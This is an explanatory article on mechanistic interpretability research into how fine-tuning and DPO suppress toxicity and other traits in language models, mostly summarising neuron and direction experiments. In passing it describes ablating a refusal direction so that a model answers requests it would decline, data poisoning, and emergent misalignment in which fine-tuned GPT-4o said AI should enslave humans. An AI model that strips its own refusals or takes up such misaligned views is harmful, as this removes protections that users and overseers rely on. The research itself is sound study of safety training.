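# How fine-tuning suppresses unwanted behaviour in language models

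## How fine-tuning changes a model, and what counts as an explanation

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by predicting the next word across a vast amount of text. Some of that text is abusive, dangerous or false, and a model that predicts it well can also produce it. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it again on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning can make a model stop insulting people, refuse to help with a crime or drop a malicious persona. It can also give a well-behaved model unwanted habits.

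The training procedure specifies which outputs should become more likely. It doesn't specify what has to change inside the model to make them so, and researchers have offered five main explanations. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a model computes its answers and of the experiments that interfere with that computation.

### Inside the model

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector for each token the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Information stays in the stream unless a later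 layer writes something that cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for each possible next token.

Two kinds of component write to the stream. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLP layers, work on one token at a time, and several of the main studies of safety training concentrate on them. Leaving out small constant terms, an MLP layer computes a weighted sum:

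MLP(x) = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the incoming stream and f is a fixed non-linear function. Each neuron i has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, which are part of the model's weights and don't change with the input. The activation mᵢ does change with the input. It measures how well x matches the key, and it scales what the neuron adds. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers, each of which makes 4,096 such additions per token. A value vector that points towards a word's own vector makes that word more likely. One they found in layer 19 makes "garbage", "trash" and several obscenities more likely.

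The sum shows why the same change in behaviour can have different causes. Training might rewrite that value vector so that it no longer makes obscenities more likely. It might alter the key, so that the neuron responds to different inputs. Or it might leave the neuron alone and change what earlier layers add to the stream, so that the neuron rarely activates. A user would see the same clean output in all three cases, but in the last the weights still contain the neuron that promotes obscenities.

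### How training moves the weights

In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts together with the responses they want. Training raises the probability of each response token yₜ, given the prompt x and the tokens before it, by maximising the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over the data. The negative of this sum is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the examples. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases, and training repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

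Researchers can also compute a gradient for the activations, which training changes only indirectly, by updating the weights. This lets them measure whether a training example teaches the model a trait such as cruelty. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) take the negative gradient at a chosen layer, which is the direction training would push the activations, and compare it with a direction that represents the trait. The example amplifies the trait if the two point the same way and weakens it if they point in opposite ways.

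Supervised fine-tuning shows the model good responses and no bad ones. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses both. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate model to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO works straight from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair the loss is

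L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

and training lowers its average over all pairs. In the formula, π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to response y after prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability from a frozen copy, the reference model. The preferred response is y⁺ and the rejected one y⁻. The function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Each logarithm therefore measures how much likelier a response has become since training began, and the loss falls as the preferred response gains on the rejected one. At the first step the model and its copy agree, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The constant β comes from a penalty on drifting away from the reference model, and a larger β means a stiffer penalty.

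Each DPO step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, giving most weight to pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. The loss depends only on the gap between the two, so it can fall because a toxic response has become less likely, even if the polite one has become no more likely. The formula has no term for toxicity, neurons or directions, so the model can learn about toxicity only from the contrast within the pairs.

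Many experiments train only a small add-on to the model, called an adapter. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a correction of rank 8 needs 16,000 numbers, where full fine-tuning would adjust a million. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. Because W₀ stays frozen, researchers can detach the adapter afterwards to recover the original model.

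### Directions, and ways to interfere with them

The several thousand numbers in an activation vector mean little individually, so researchers look for directions in activation space along which the size of an activation's component tracks a concept. If the stream has a larger component along a "toxicity" direction when the text is abusive, the direction represents toxicity, at least in that weak sense.

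One way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies the activations by a learned vector and turns the result into a probability. Lee and colleagues trained one on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They used the learned vector as the toxicity direction. A probe's accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

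A persona vector comes from subtraction. To build one for "evil", Grant and colleagues follow a recipe that Chen and colleagues published in 2025. They prompt a language model to answer a set of questions in an evil persona and then in a benign one, and a second model discards answers that fail to fit. They run the model under study on both sets, average its activations over the response tokens at each layer, and take the difference:

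v = mean activation on evil responses − mean activation on benign responses

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the whole process can start from a plain-language description of the trait. However, the subtraction also picks up any other difference between the two sets, such as tone or length.

Steering adds or subtracts a vector from the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. When Lee and colleagues subtracted their toxicity direction from the last layer of GPT-2, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245. Ablation removes something entirely, such as a direction in the activations. To ablate a direction r of length one, researchers replace each activation h with h − (h · r)r, which removes the part of h along r. Doing this with a refusal direction can make a chatbot answer requests it would otherwise decline, but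 it can also damage the model more generally. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that one model produced nonsense after this operation. In such a case, the loss of refusals is weak evidence about how refusal works.

Activation patching is a more controlled intervention because it swaps in activations from a real run. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers save the activations from "The Louvre is in", insert some of them into the Colosseum run, and check whether the answer moves towards "Paris". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so the components that shift the answer must deal with the landmark rather than grammar or language. To study fine-tuning, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) patch between versions of a model in *How Does DPO Reduce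 Toxicity?*. They set chosen neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO and measure how much of the drop in toxicity this reproduces.

A behaviour may not have a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds geometrically distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, although they share a large component, and removing it weakens every kind of refusal.

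### What an explanation has to show

Two patching experiments can test the claim that DPO reduces toxicity by lowering the activations of a certain group of neurons. Copying the lowered activations into the original model tests whether they are sufficient for the reduction, and restoring the old activations in the trained model tests whether they are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If a behaviour needs both components A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, but breaking A alone destroys the behaviour. If either component is enough, restoring A alone restores the behaviour, but breaking A alone appears harmless because B still produces it. Some models also have backup components that become active when the main one fails, so deleting a component can have a small effect even when it plays a large role.

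An intervention can also work simply because any large enough disturbance changes what a model writes. A matched random control tests for this by repeating the intervention with a random direction of equal size or rank. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses three increasingly strict versions of this control. The first uses random vectors of the same length as the real one. The second builds vectors from the same examples with their labels shuffled, and the third picks vectors that disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount as the real one. Across 109 steering settings, the real vectors moved the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the effects of all three controls stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the direction matters for steering, but weaker evidence about mechanism, since other directions might work as well.

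### Removing a trait and keeping one out

Discussions of fine-tuning often conflate two problems. In the first, the model already has an unwanted trait and developers want to reduce it, as when they use DPO on a model that produces toxic text. In the second, the model lacks the trait but the training data display it, perhaps because someone has poisoned the data or because the examples that teach a useful skill also show the trait. The gradient then pushes the model towards the trait, and developers want it to learn the other things the data teach without acquiring the trait.

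A method can stop a model from learning a trait but fail to remove the trait from a model that already has it. Grant and colleagues compared preventative steering, which adds the trait's vector during training and removes it afterwards, with inoculation prompting, which asks for the trait in the training prompts and drops the request at test time. On their strongest "evil" data, both methods kept a fresh model's score in the low thirties out of 100, compared with 92 with no defence. When the model was already evil before training, steering lowered the score by 61 points relative to undefended training, while inoculation with a rotating set of three prompts lowered it by less than one. An explanation of how a model avoids learning a trait therefore can't be assumed to explain how it loses one.

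The main test case for prevention is emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that follows training on narrow harmful data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of selected questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. When the later GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned, the share was about half.

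In one control by Betley and colleagues, the user in the training data openly asked for insecure code, say for teaching purposes, and training on the same code produced no comparable misalignment. They infer that the assistant's apparent intent drives the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* adds a reason why misalignment spreads beyond the training task. A model can learn just the narrow task, the paper reports, but the general solution is more stable and efficient.

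The effect suits experiments on prevention because researchers can measure the trait on tasks very different from the one that caused it. It also depends on the training method. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), LoRA training on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, broadly misaligned and moved its activations towards a misalignment direction. Full fine-tuning of the same model produced no broad misalignment and moved the activations away from that direction. Grant and colleagues trained only adapters, so their findings may not apply to full fine-tuning.

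### Five accounts and their predictions

Lee and colleagues propose a bypass account for toxicity, in which training leaves the weights that produce the behaviour almost unchanged, and small changes elsewhere keep the residual stream from activating them. In a second account, targeted directional suppression, training reduces the behaviour by acting along the direction that represents it. Yang and colleagues find a shift along this direction, spread across all the MLP neurons.

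Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) report in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* that safety training slightly changes MLP weights in a way that pushes unsafe inputs in particular into the weights' null space, the set of vectors that a matrix maps to zero. The model comes to treat these inputs as a separate class and responds to them differently.

Absorption is a proposed explanation for how a model can be prevented from learning a trait. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), strengthening a trait during training reduces the pressure to learn it. If a prompt, vector or detachable adapter already supplies the trait, the weights have less left to learn. In the trait-specific version of this explanation, the added object must represent the trait. In the non-specific version, any sufficiently strong object would absorb or disrupt learning, whatever it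 represents. The non-specific version is chiefly a rival hypothesis, which researchers test using random vectors and irrelevant prompts.

The last account is conditionalisation. A 2026 research post, *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, defines a trait as conditionalised to a pattern when the fine-tuned model shows the trait much more strongly on prompts with the pattern than on varied prompts without it. The model has learned the trait but shows it mostly in contexts like those it was trained on.

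The mechanisms lead to different expectations for three kinds of test:

| Account | Matched random vector or irrelevant prompt | Side effects | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Little effect, unless it happens to steer the stream clear of the triggers | Slight, because the weights barely move | The behaviour returns quickly, since its weights survive |
| Targeted directional suppression | Little effect | Strongest on traits whose directions overlap with the target | The behaviour returns once training pushes back along the direction |
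| Different response | Little effect | Refusal of safe requests that resemble unsafe ones | A small weight change undoes the diversion |
| Trait-specific absorption | No protection | The model still learns the other lessons in the data | Without the added object, the model learns the trait at about the normal rate |
| Non-specific absorption | As much protection as the trait's own vector gives | Wanted lessons suffer along with the unwanted one | The model learns the trait at about the normal rate |
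| Conditionalisation | Any fixed cue gives some protection | Wanted lessons also stay tied to the cue | The trait returns quickly, or at once if the cue reappears |

No single column is enough to tell the explanations apart. A trait's fast return under further training is consistent with bypass, suppression and diversion. Protection by a random object is consistent with both conditionalisation and non-specific absorption. Distinguishing those two requires putting the object back at test time, because a conditionalised trait should reappear with it.

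More than one of these accounts can be true at once. A model that bypasses its toxic neurons has to shift its residual stream, and the shift may well be along the toxicity direction. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) combines absorption with conditionalisation. It argues that the training prompt brings the model's existing behaviour closer to the training data, which reduces the pressure to learn the trait in general. It also argues that the model may end up showing the trait only when something in the context triggers it.

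Targeted suppression depends entirely on which direction the intervention uses, whereas non-specific absorption depends only on the intervention's strength, and real results can fall between the two. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on data that pass on a preference for owls. Ordinary training gave a preference score of 0.154. Holding the model in place along the owl direction during training cut the score to 0.020, while doing the same along a random direction at right angles to it only cut it to 0.130, much as expected from targeted suppression. But using a direction built from the same prompts with the animal labels shuffled cut the score to 0.026, even though the model still drifted noticeably along the owl direction. With only the random control, the effect would have looked specific to owls, but the shuffled control casts doubt on that.

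## The view that fine-tuning bypasses the behaviour and leaves it in place

The bypass account holds that fine-tuning leaves the old ability largely intact and adds a small change that keeps the model from using it. Two research groups developed versions of this account between November 2023 and July 2024. One group taught small transformers artificial tasks such as counting letters, and the other trained GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model from 2019, to write less toxic text. Of the five accounts, this was the first based on a close study of a model's internals.

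### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

Lee and colleagues used their toxicity probe to search the weights of GPT-2 medium. They picked the 128 of its 98,304 MLP neurons whose value vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the probe. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

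Several of the 128 vectors promote a particular kind of abuse. One in layer 12 promotes "delusional" and "arrogant", and one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace" and "coward". To check that such vectors affect what the model writes, Lee and colleagues took the layer-19 vector that promotes "garbage" and "trash" and subtracted it from the residual stream at the last layer. They used an automated tool, Perspective API, to score the model's continuations of 1,199 prompts that tend to draw extremely toxic text from language models. The subtraction lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305. They chose the size of the subtraction by hand, so the result shows that the vector can influence the output, but not how much its neuron normally contributes.

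They then built the training data for DPO, using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. The preferred response was GPT-2's ordinary continuation, and the rejected one was generated with PPLM, which uses a classifier's gradients to push a model's activations towards a chosen attribute as it writes. Here the classifier was the toxicity probe. They made 24,576 pairs, though training converged after about 6,700.

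DPO cut the toxicity score by just over half, from 0.453 to 0.208. The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary English, with its perplexity on Wikipedia text (higher is worse) rising from 21.7 to 23.3.

### How the same neurons fall silent

Lee and colleagues found almost no difference between the model's weights before and after DPO. The token embeddings, attention heads, MLP layers, and the keys and values of the toxic neurons all kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original weights. The neurons that promote insults were still in the model, but the most toxic of them had much lower average activations on the same 1,199 prompts after DPO.

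A neuron's activation is f(k · x), so if its key k has hardly changed, the drop must come mainly from the incoming stream x. Lee and colleagues call the set of streams that switch a neuron on its activation region:

γ(k) = {x : f(k · x) > 0}

They measured how far DPO had moved the stream by running the same prompts through both models and subtracting, just before a given MLP layer:

δ = x after DPO − x before DPO

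At layer 19, this offset was much the same across prompts, and it moved the residual stream out of the region that activates the toxic neuron in that layer.

An example with invented numbers shows how little movement this can take. Suppose a toxic neuron has the key k = (2, −1) and receives the stream x = (50, 97) before training and (47.6, 98.2) after.

Before: k · x = 2 × 50 − 97 = 3

After: k · x = 2 × 47.6 − 98.2 = −3

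GPT-2's non-linear function, GELU, turns an input of 3 into about 3.0 and an input of −3 into about −0.004. The neuron used to add about three times its value vector to the stream, and now adds almost nothing. Its weights have not changed, and the stream has moved by about 2.5% of its length.

Lee and colleagues expected the offset to come from value vectors in earlier layers shifting in its direction, but they found that most had shifted the opposite way. These shifts can still produce the offset because GELU gives an idle neuron a slightly negative activation instead of zero, and multiplying the change in its value vector by a negative number reverses the change.

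To continue the example, suppose 1,000 earlier neurons are idle on this prompt, each with an activation of −0.1, and training adds (0.024, −0.012) to each of their value vectors. Each neuron's contribution to the stream changes by (−0.0024, 0.0012), for a total of (−2.4, 1.2), the shift that switched off the toxic neuron. If the value vectors have length 1, each still has a cosine similarity above 0.999 with its original, so comparing the weights one vector at a time would show no notable change.

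Spreading the change so thinly also helps preserve the rest of what the model has learned. Lee and colleagues found further support for the bypass account when they intervened on the surviving neurons and brought the toxicity back, fully in GPT-2 and partly in Llama 2.

The account only partly fits Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. DPO lowered its toxicity score from 0.359 to 0.138, and again the weights barely changed, but the earlier value vectors did not shift in the pattern seen in GPT-2. Llama 2 computes each activation as the product of two quantities, one of which acts as a gate, and both fell in the toxic neurons. The gate also depends on the incoming stream, so a shift in the stream could still be the cause, but it would have to arise in some other way. The toxic neurons therefore remain but become less active in both models, while only GPT-2 showed the distributed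 offset.

### Wrappers around old abilities

The study of artificial tasks came slightly earlier. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, wanted to know whether fine-tuning deletes an ability, transforms it slightly or makes the model rely on a different one. Nobody has a full list of what a commercial language model can do or of what it saw in training, so they built small models whose abilities they knew. (Jain and one co-author, Lubana, also worked on *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, the 2024 study behind the "different response" account.)

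They define a model as having an ability if a linear readout, trained on the activations at some layer, gives the right answers, whatever the model itself outputs. If the model learned to compute f(x) in pretraining and the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is a simple operation that researchers can trace to particular neurons or layers, then g is a "wrapper" around the old ability.

In the main experiment, a small transformer first learned to count the letters in strings and was then trained further to count only the letter b. In some versions of the second data set, every string contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. Here the old ability f is counting a's, and the wrapper g is adding one. A model that had hardly ever practised counting b's learned this shortcut. It did well on test strings with exactly one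 more b than a and badly on other strings.

To find the wrapper, Jain and colleagues searched the fine-tuned model for neurons whose removal would most improve its counting of a's. When fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, which means small weight updates, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and made the new one correspondingly worse. This is the best evidence in the study. The search used examples of the old task, but a model can relearn little about counting through the deletion of so few neurons, so most of the original mechanism must have survived.

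Linear probes gave weaker support. They could usually recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's intermediate layers about as well as from the original's, which is enough for the model to have the ability by the study's definition. But the later layers may never use that number, and in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge care with such inferences.

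The third test, reverse fine-tuning, retrained the model on its original task. If the ability came back much faster than a comparable model could learn it from scratch, fine-tuning had probably not destroyed it. Jain and colleagues report that models reuse the old ability "after only a few gradient steps", but the speed varied widely. After 10,000 updates of fine-tuning, models with plenty of earlier practice at counting b's recovered the counting of a's within 100 to 1,000 updates. The model that had learned the shortcut needed about 3,000. A comparison model that had previously learned to count only b's needed 4,500, and learned to count a's only at the higher learning rate. Revival was therefore slowest in the setting where pruning had exposed a wrapper, and it saved only about a third of the training there.

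A test closer to ordinary language used models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple English stories. The models first learned to write stories with features such as foreshadowing and plot twists, and were then trained on data meant to stop them writing twists. The simplest method, filtering out stories with twists, left twists in 44% or 69% of the output, depending on the learning rate. A method that added randomisation reduced the share to 12%, the same as in a control model that had never trained on twists. After 30 updates of retraining on twists, the share rose to 44% or 56% in the suppressed models, compared with 31% in the control. After 3,000 updates, the gap had almost closed. The suppressed models had kept something that helped them relearn twists, although the control also learned quickly.

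How much survived depended on how gently the researchers trained the models. In other models, they used a tool called Tracr to write the counting program directly into the weights, which makes the attention patterns easy to read. After fine-tuning on b's at a low learning rate, these models still attended to the a's. The pattern changed only with a higher learning rate and data that offered no shortcut. Light fine-tuning is therefore likely to produce a wrapper when an old ability almost solves the new task. More intensive training on a different task may do more lasting damage to the old ability.

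### What nearly identical weights can show

A cosine similarity above 0.99 is, on its own, weak evidence that training removed nothing, because fine-tuned models tend to score this highly whatever they have learned. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that the direction of a language model's parameters hardly changes during continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Separately pretrained models have similarities close to zero. Researchers therefore use the measure to identify which base model a developer started from, as *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes. A fine-tuned model would probably have a similarity close to 1 whether training had bypassed the toxic behaviour or erased it.

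Tiny changes to the weights can also badly damage a model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that the open models OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B depend critically on a few individual weights. Setting those to zero would hardly alter the direction of a matrix with millions of entries. However, zeroing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it was harmless.

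A model can lose behaviour even when its MLP neurons are unchanged. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six preference-training methods using adapters trained only on the attention layers, which left the MLP weights exactly as they were. One method, ORPO, still cut Llama-3.2-3B's average score on a general benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12. Comparing weights can't settle whether such a loss of visible competence is easy to reverse.

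The remaining evidence for bypass in GPT-2 is therefore the drop in activations and the successful restoration of toxicity. The toxic neurons' activations fell as the output became less toxic, but this doesn't show that the drop caused the improvement, because DPO changed the activations of many other neurons at the same time.

Lee and colleagues' result may also depend on their training data. They used the same probe to identify the toxic neurons and to generate the toxic responses, which they produced by pushing the model along the probe's direction. This may have given DPO an unusually clear signal to move away from that direction. Training on toxic text written by people might produce a less clear-cut change.

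The two studies also differ in how concentrated the changes were. Jain and colleagues found wrappers concentrated in a few neurons, while the change in GPT-2 was spread over many layers. Lee and colleagues suggest that this might be because DPO penalises drifting from the reference model, whereas ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty and so allows large local changes. Neither group tested this by varying the penalty. The penalty can't be the only reason that weights barely move, because Zeng and colleagues saw the same stability after supervised fine-tuning and continued pretraining. Differences in task, model size or learning rate could matter as much.

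### What later work kept and revised

The main follow-up on toxicity is by Yang and colleagues, including Andrew Lee, who led the GPT-2 work. They repeated the DPO experiment with the same kind of preference pairs on GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In all four, the value vectors again had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their pre-DPO versions. Yang and colleagues also kept the broader conclusion about safety, describing harmful abilities from pretraining as "merely thinly masked" after DPO. Researchers are still examining that possibility with relearning tests, and *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) checks whether suppressed behaviour returns even after training on unrelated reasoning problems.

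The reversal that produced GPT-2's offset depends on many neurons having slightly negative activations, and in this respect GPT-2 is not representative of newer models. Yang and colleagues found that 87% of GPT-2 medium's MLP neurons have negative activations on average, compared with about half in the three newer models. That may be one reason the pattern did not appear in Llama 2.

The comparison by Sinha and colleagues also gives reason not to extend the GPT-2 result to language models in general, although it didn't involve toxicity and so doesn't test the bypass account directly. They trained models from three families on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference data set, and tested how well a linear probe could tell preferred responses from rejected ones. DPO made the two harder to separate in Llama-3.2 and Qwen3, while PPO and SimPO left the separation about the same. The same method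 could also have different internal effects in different families. They conclude that any claim about what a training method does inside a model should name the architecture and the layer.

The largest revision concerns the toxic neurons. In the original account, DPO reduces toxicity mainly by lowering these neurons' activations. When Yang and colleagues copied only those lowered activations into the models as they were before DPO, they reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of its effect, which suggests that most of the reduction came from changes elsewhere.

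## The view that fine-tuning shifts activity along a direction for the behaviour

Yang and colleagues trace most of the fall in toxicity after DPO to small shifts in neuron activations throughout the MLP layers. Few of these neurons promote toxic words, but together their shifts move the residual stream away from the toxicity direction. This is the most detailed evidence that fine-tuning suppresses a behaviour by shifting activity along its direction. A separate argument comes from the DPO loss, whose gradient, in the simplest case, pushes the model's final activations along a single vector, much as steering does.

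### How little the toxic neurons explain

Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B with DPO, and fitted a toxicity probe to the last layer of each. They scored the models' continuations with Detoxify, an automated classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic. (GPT-2's scores therefore differ from those that Lee and colleagues obtained with Perspective API.)

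To test how much the toxic neurons contribute, they patched in the post-DPO activations of the 256 neurons in each model whose value vectors align best with the probe. This reproduced 23.9% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. A stricter definition, which counts only neurons whose value vectors promote recognisably toxic words, left between 3 and 59 neurons per model. Patching those reproduced 19.7% of the reduction in GPT-2 and less than 2% in each of the other models.

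The share depends on the method. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an earlier version of the study, put it at 31.8% after ablating the most toxic neurons, while Yang et al., in *Toxic Neurons Aren’t Enough to Explain DPO*, measured projections onto the probe and got 4.9%. All these figures leave most of the effect unexplained. They don't contradict Lee and colleagues' success in bringing toxicity back by intervening on the surviving neurons, because activating a neuron may produce insults even if switching it off does little to prevent them.

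### Measuring each neuron's push

To find out how DPO changes a neuron's contribution to toxicity, Yang and colleagues take what the neuron adds to the residual stream, project it onto the probe before and after training, and subtract:

Δᵢ = (mᵢvᵢ − m′ᵢv′ᵢ) · w / |w|

Here mᵢ and vᵢ are the activation and value vector of neuron i before DPO, and m′ᵢ and v′ᵢ are the same quantities afterwards. The formula divides the probe vector w by its length. The activations are averages over 20 generated tokens for each of the 1,199 test prompts. A positive Δᵢ means that the neuron contributes less to toxicity after DPO, or does more to cancel it.

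DPO barely changes the value vectors, so the formula is close to a simpler one:

Δᵢ ≈ (mᵢ − m′ᵢ) aᵢ, where aᵢ = vᵢ · w / |w|

The number aᵢ is the component of the value vector along the probe. If it is positive, the neuron is toxic-aligned, and Δᵢ is positive when the activation falls. If it is negative, the neuron is anti-toxic, and Δᵢ is positive when the activation rises. Yang and colleagues also divide neurons by whether their activation was positive or negative before DPO, which gives four groups of neurons that reduce toxicity:

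| Group | Value vector | Activation before DPO | Change during DPO | Share in GPT-2 | Share in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | Toxic-aligned | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| TN | Toxic-aligned | Negative | Falls further below zero | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| AP | Anti-toxic | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| AN | Anti-toxic | Negative | Rises towards zero or above | 50.9% | 25.5% |

The shares are percentages of the neurons with a positive Δᵢ. The original bypass account concerned only the most toxic neurons in the first group.

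Two neurons with opposite alignments can both reduce activity along the toxicity probe's direction. In an example with invented numbers, neuron A is toxic-aligned, with a component of 0.2 along the probe, and its activation falls from 1.5 to 1.2. Neuron B is anti-toxic, with a component of −0.1, and its activation rises from −0.4 to −0.1.

Neuron A: Δ = (1.5 − 1.2) × 0.2 = 0.06

Neuron B: Δ = (−0.4 − (−0.1)) × (−0.1) = 0.03

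Before training, neuron B added a little toxicity because its negative activation reversed its anti-toxic value vector. After training, its activation is closer to zero, so it adds less. Together the two neurons lower the stream's projection onto the probe by 0.09.

"Anti-toxic" describes only the direction of a neuron's value vector. When Yang and colleagues reversed the most anti-toxic value vectors, several pointed towards swear words, but the original vectors need not promote politeness. Most neurons in either group are also only slightly aligned with or against the toxicity direction. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama's residual stream, typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.016. The grouping depends only on the sign of aᵢ, so it labels every neuron toxic-aligned or anti-toxic, however weak its connection with toxicity.

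### Reproducing the effect of DPO

Yang and colleagues then copied the post-DPO activations of all four groups into the original models. They also tried two interventions that need no fine-tuned model. One was ordinary steering with the probe vector at the last layer. The other, which they call activation editing, slightly changes the activations of many neurons. The table gives the resulting toxicity scores.

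| Intervention | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Steering with the probe | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Patching the 256 most toxic-aligned neurons | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Patching all four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Editing 55% of neurons by 1% | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

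(For Mistral after DPO, the study gives 0.191 in its main results but 0.221 in an appendix.)

Patching all four groups reproduced 85% of DPO's reduction in Llama, 94% in Gemma, and about 120% in GPT-2 and Mistral. In Llama, the toxic-aligned neurons with positive activations accounted for little of the reduction. Patching them alone lowered the toxicity score only from 0.496 to 0.488. Adding the anti-toxic neurons with negative activations lowered it to 0.465, and adding the two remaining groups lowered it to 0.391 and then 0.278.

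For activation editing, the researchers select a fraction of the neurons in each group, ranked by cosine similarity with the probe, and change each activation by 1% in whichever direction lowers the projection. Activations fall in toxic-aligned neurons, so 2.00 becomes 1.98 and −2.00 becomes −2.02. They rise in anti-toxic neurons, so 2.00 becomes 2.02 and −2.00 becomes −1.98. Editing 55% of Llama's neurons gave the same toxicity score as DPO. Log perplexity was lower than after DPO (1.96 against 2.69), but the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real text.

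Yang and colleagues also estimated the toxicity direction more crudely, by averaging the token vectors of five swear words and subtracting the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". Editing 60% of Llama's neurons along this direction lowered toxicity to 0.258, so the result doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one probe.

These experiments are good evidence that many small changes along a toxicity direction are enough to produce an effect as large as DPO's, but weaker evidence that DPO works that way.

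### What the choice of neurons guarantees

Yang and colleagues chose the four groups because their neurons reduce the projection onto the probe. That choice leaves out the neurons that DPO moved the other way, which make up 42% of the total in GPT-2 and between 47% and 48% in the other models. In the earlier example, suppose that a third neuron, C, is toxic-aligned with a component of 0.05 and that its activation rises from 0.2 to 0.8:

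Neuron C: Δ = (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.05 = −0.03

The real net reduction is now 0.06, but a patch that copies only A and B still lowers the projection by 0.09. Yang and colleagues offer the same explanation for why their patch beats DPO. The larger effect of their patch is therefore not evidence that they have found a purer form of the mechanism. In Llama and Gemma, the patch falls short of DPO even though this selection favours it. This may be because the patch doesn't change the attention layers, or because it replaces activations that vary from token to token with fixed averages.

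The patch is also very large, setting the activations of more than 57,000 neurons in GPT-2 and almost 240,000 in Llama, over half of the MLP neurons in each. A patch that large would probably reproduce much of DPO's effect under many different accounts of the mechanism.

The selection also explains the most striking result, that toxic-aligned neurons fall in activation while anti-toxic neurons rise. The four groups include only neurons with a positive Δᵢ, and the value vectors stay nearly fixed, so the sign of aᵢ determines whether a neuron's activation rose or fell.

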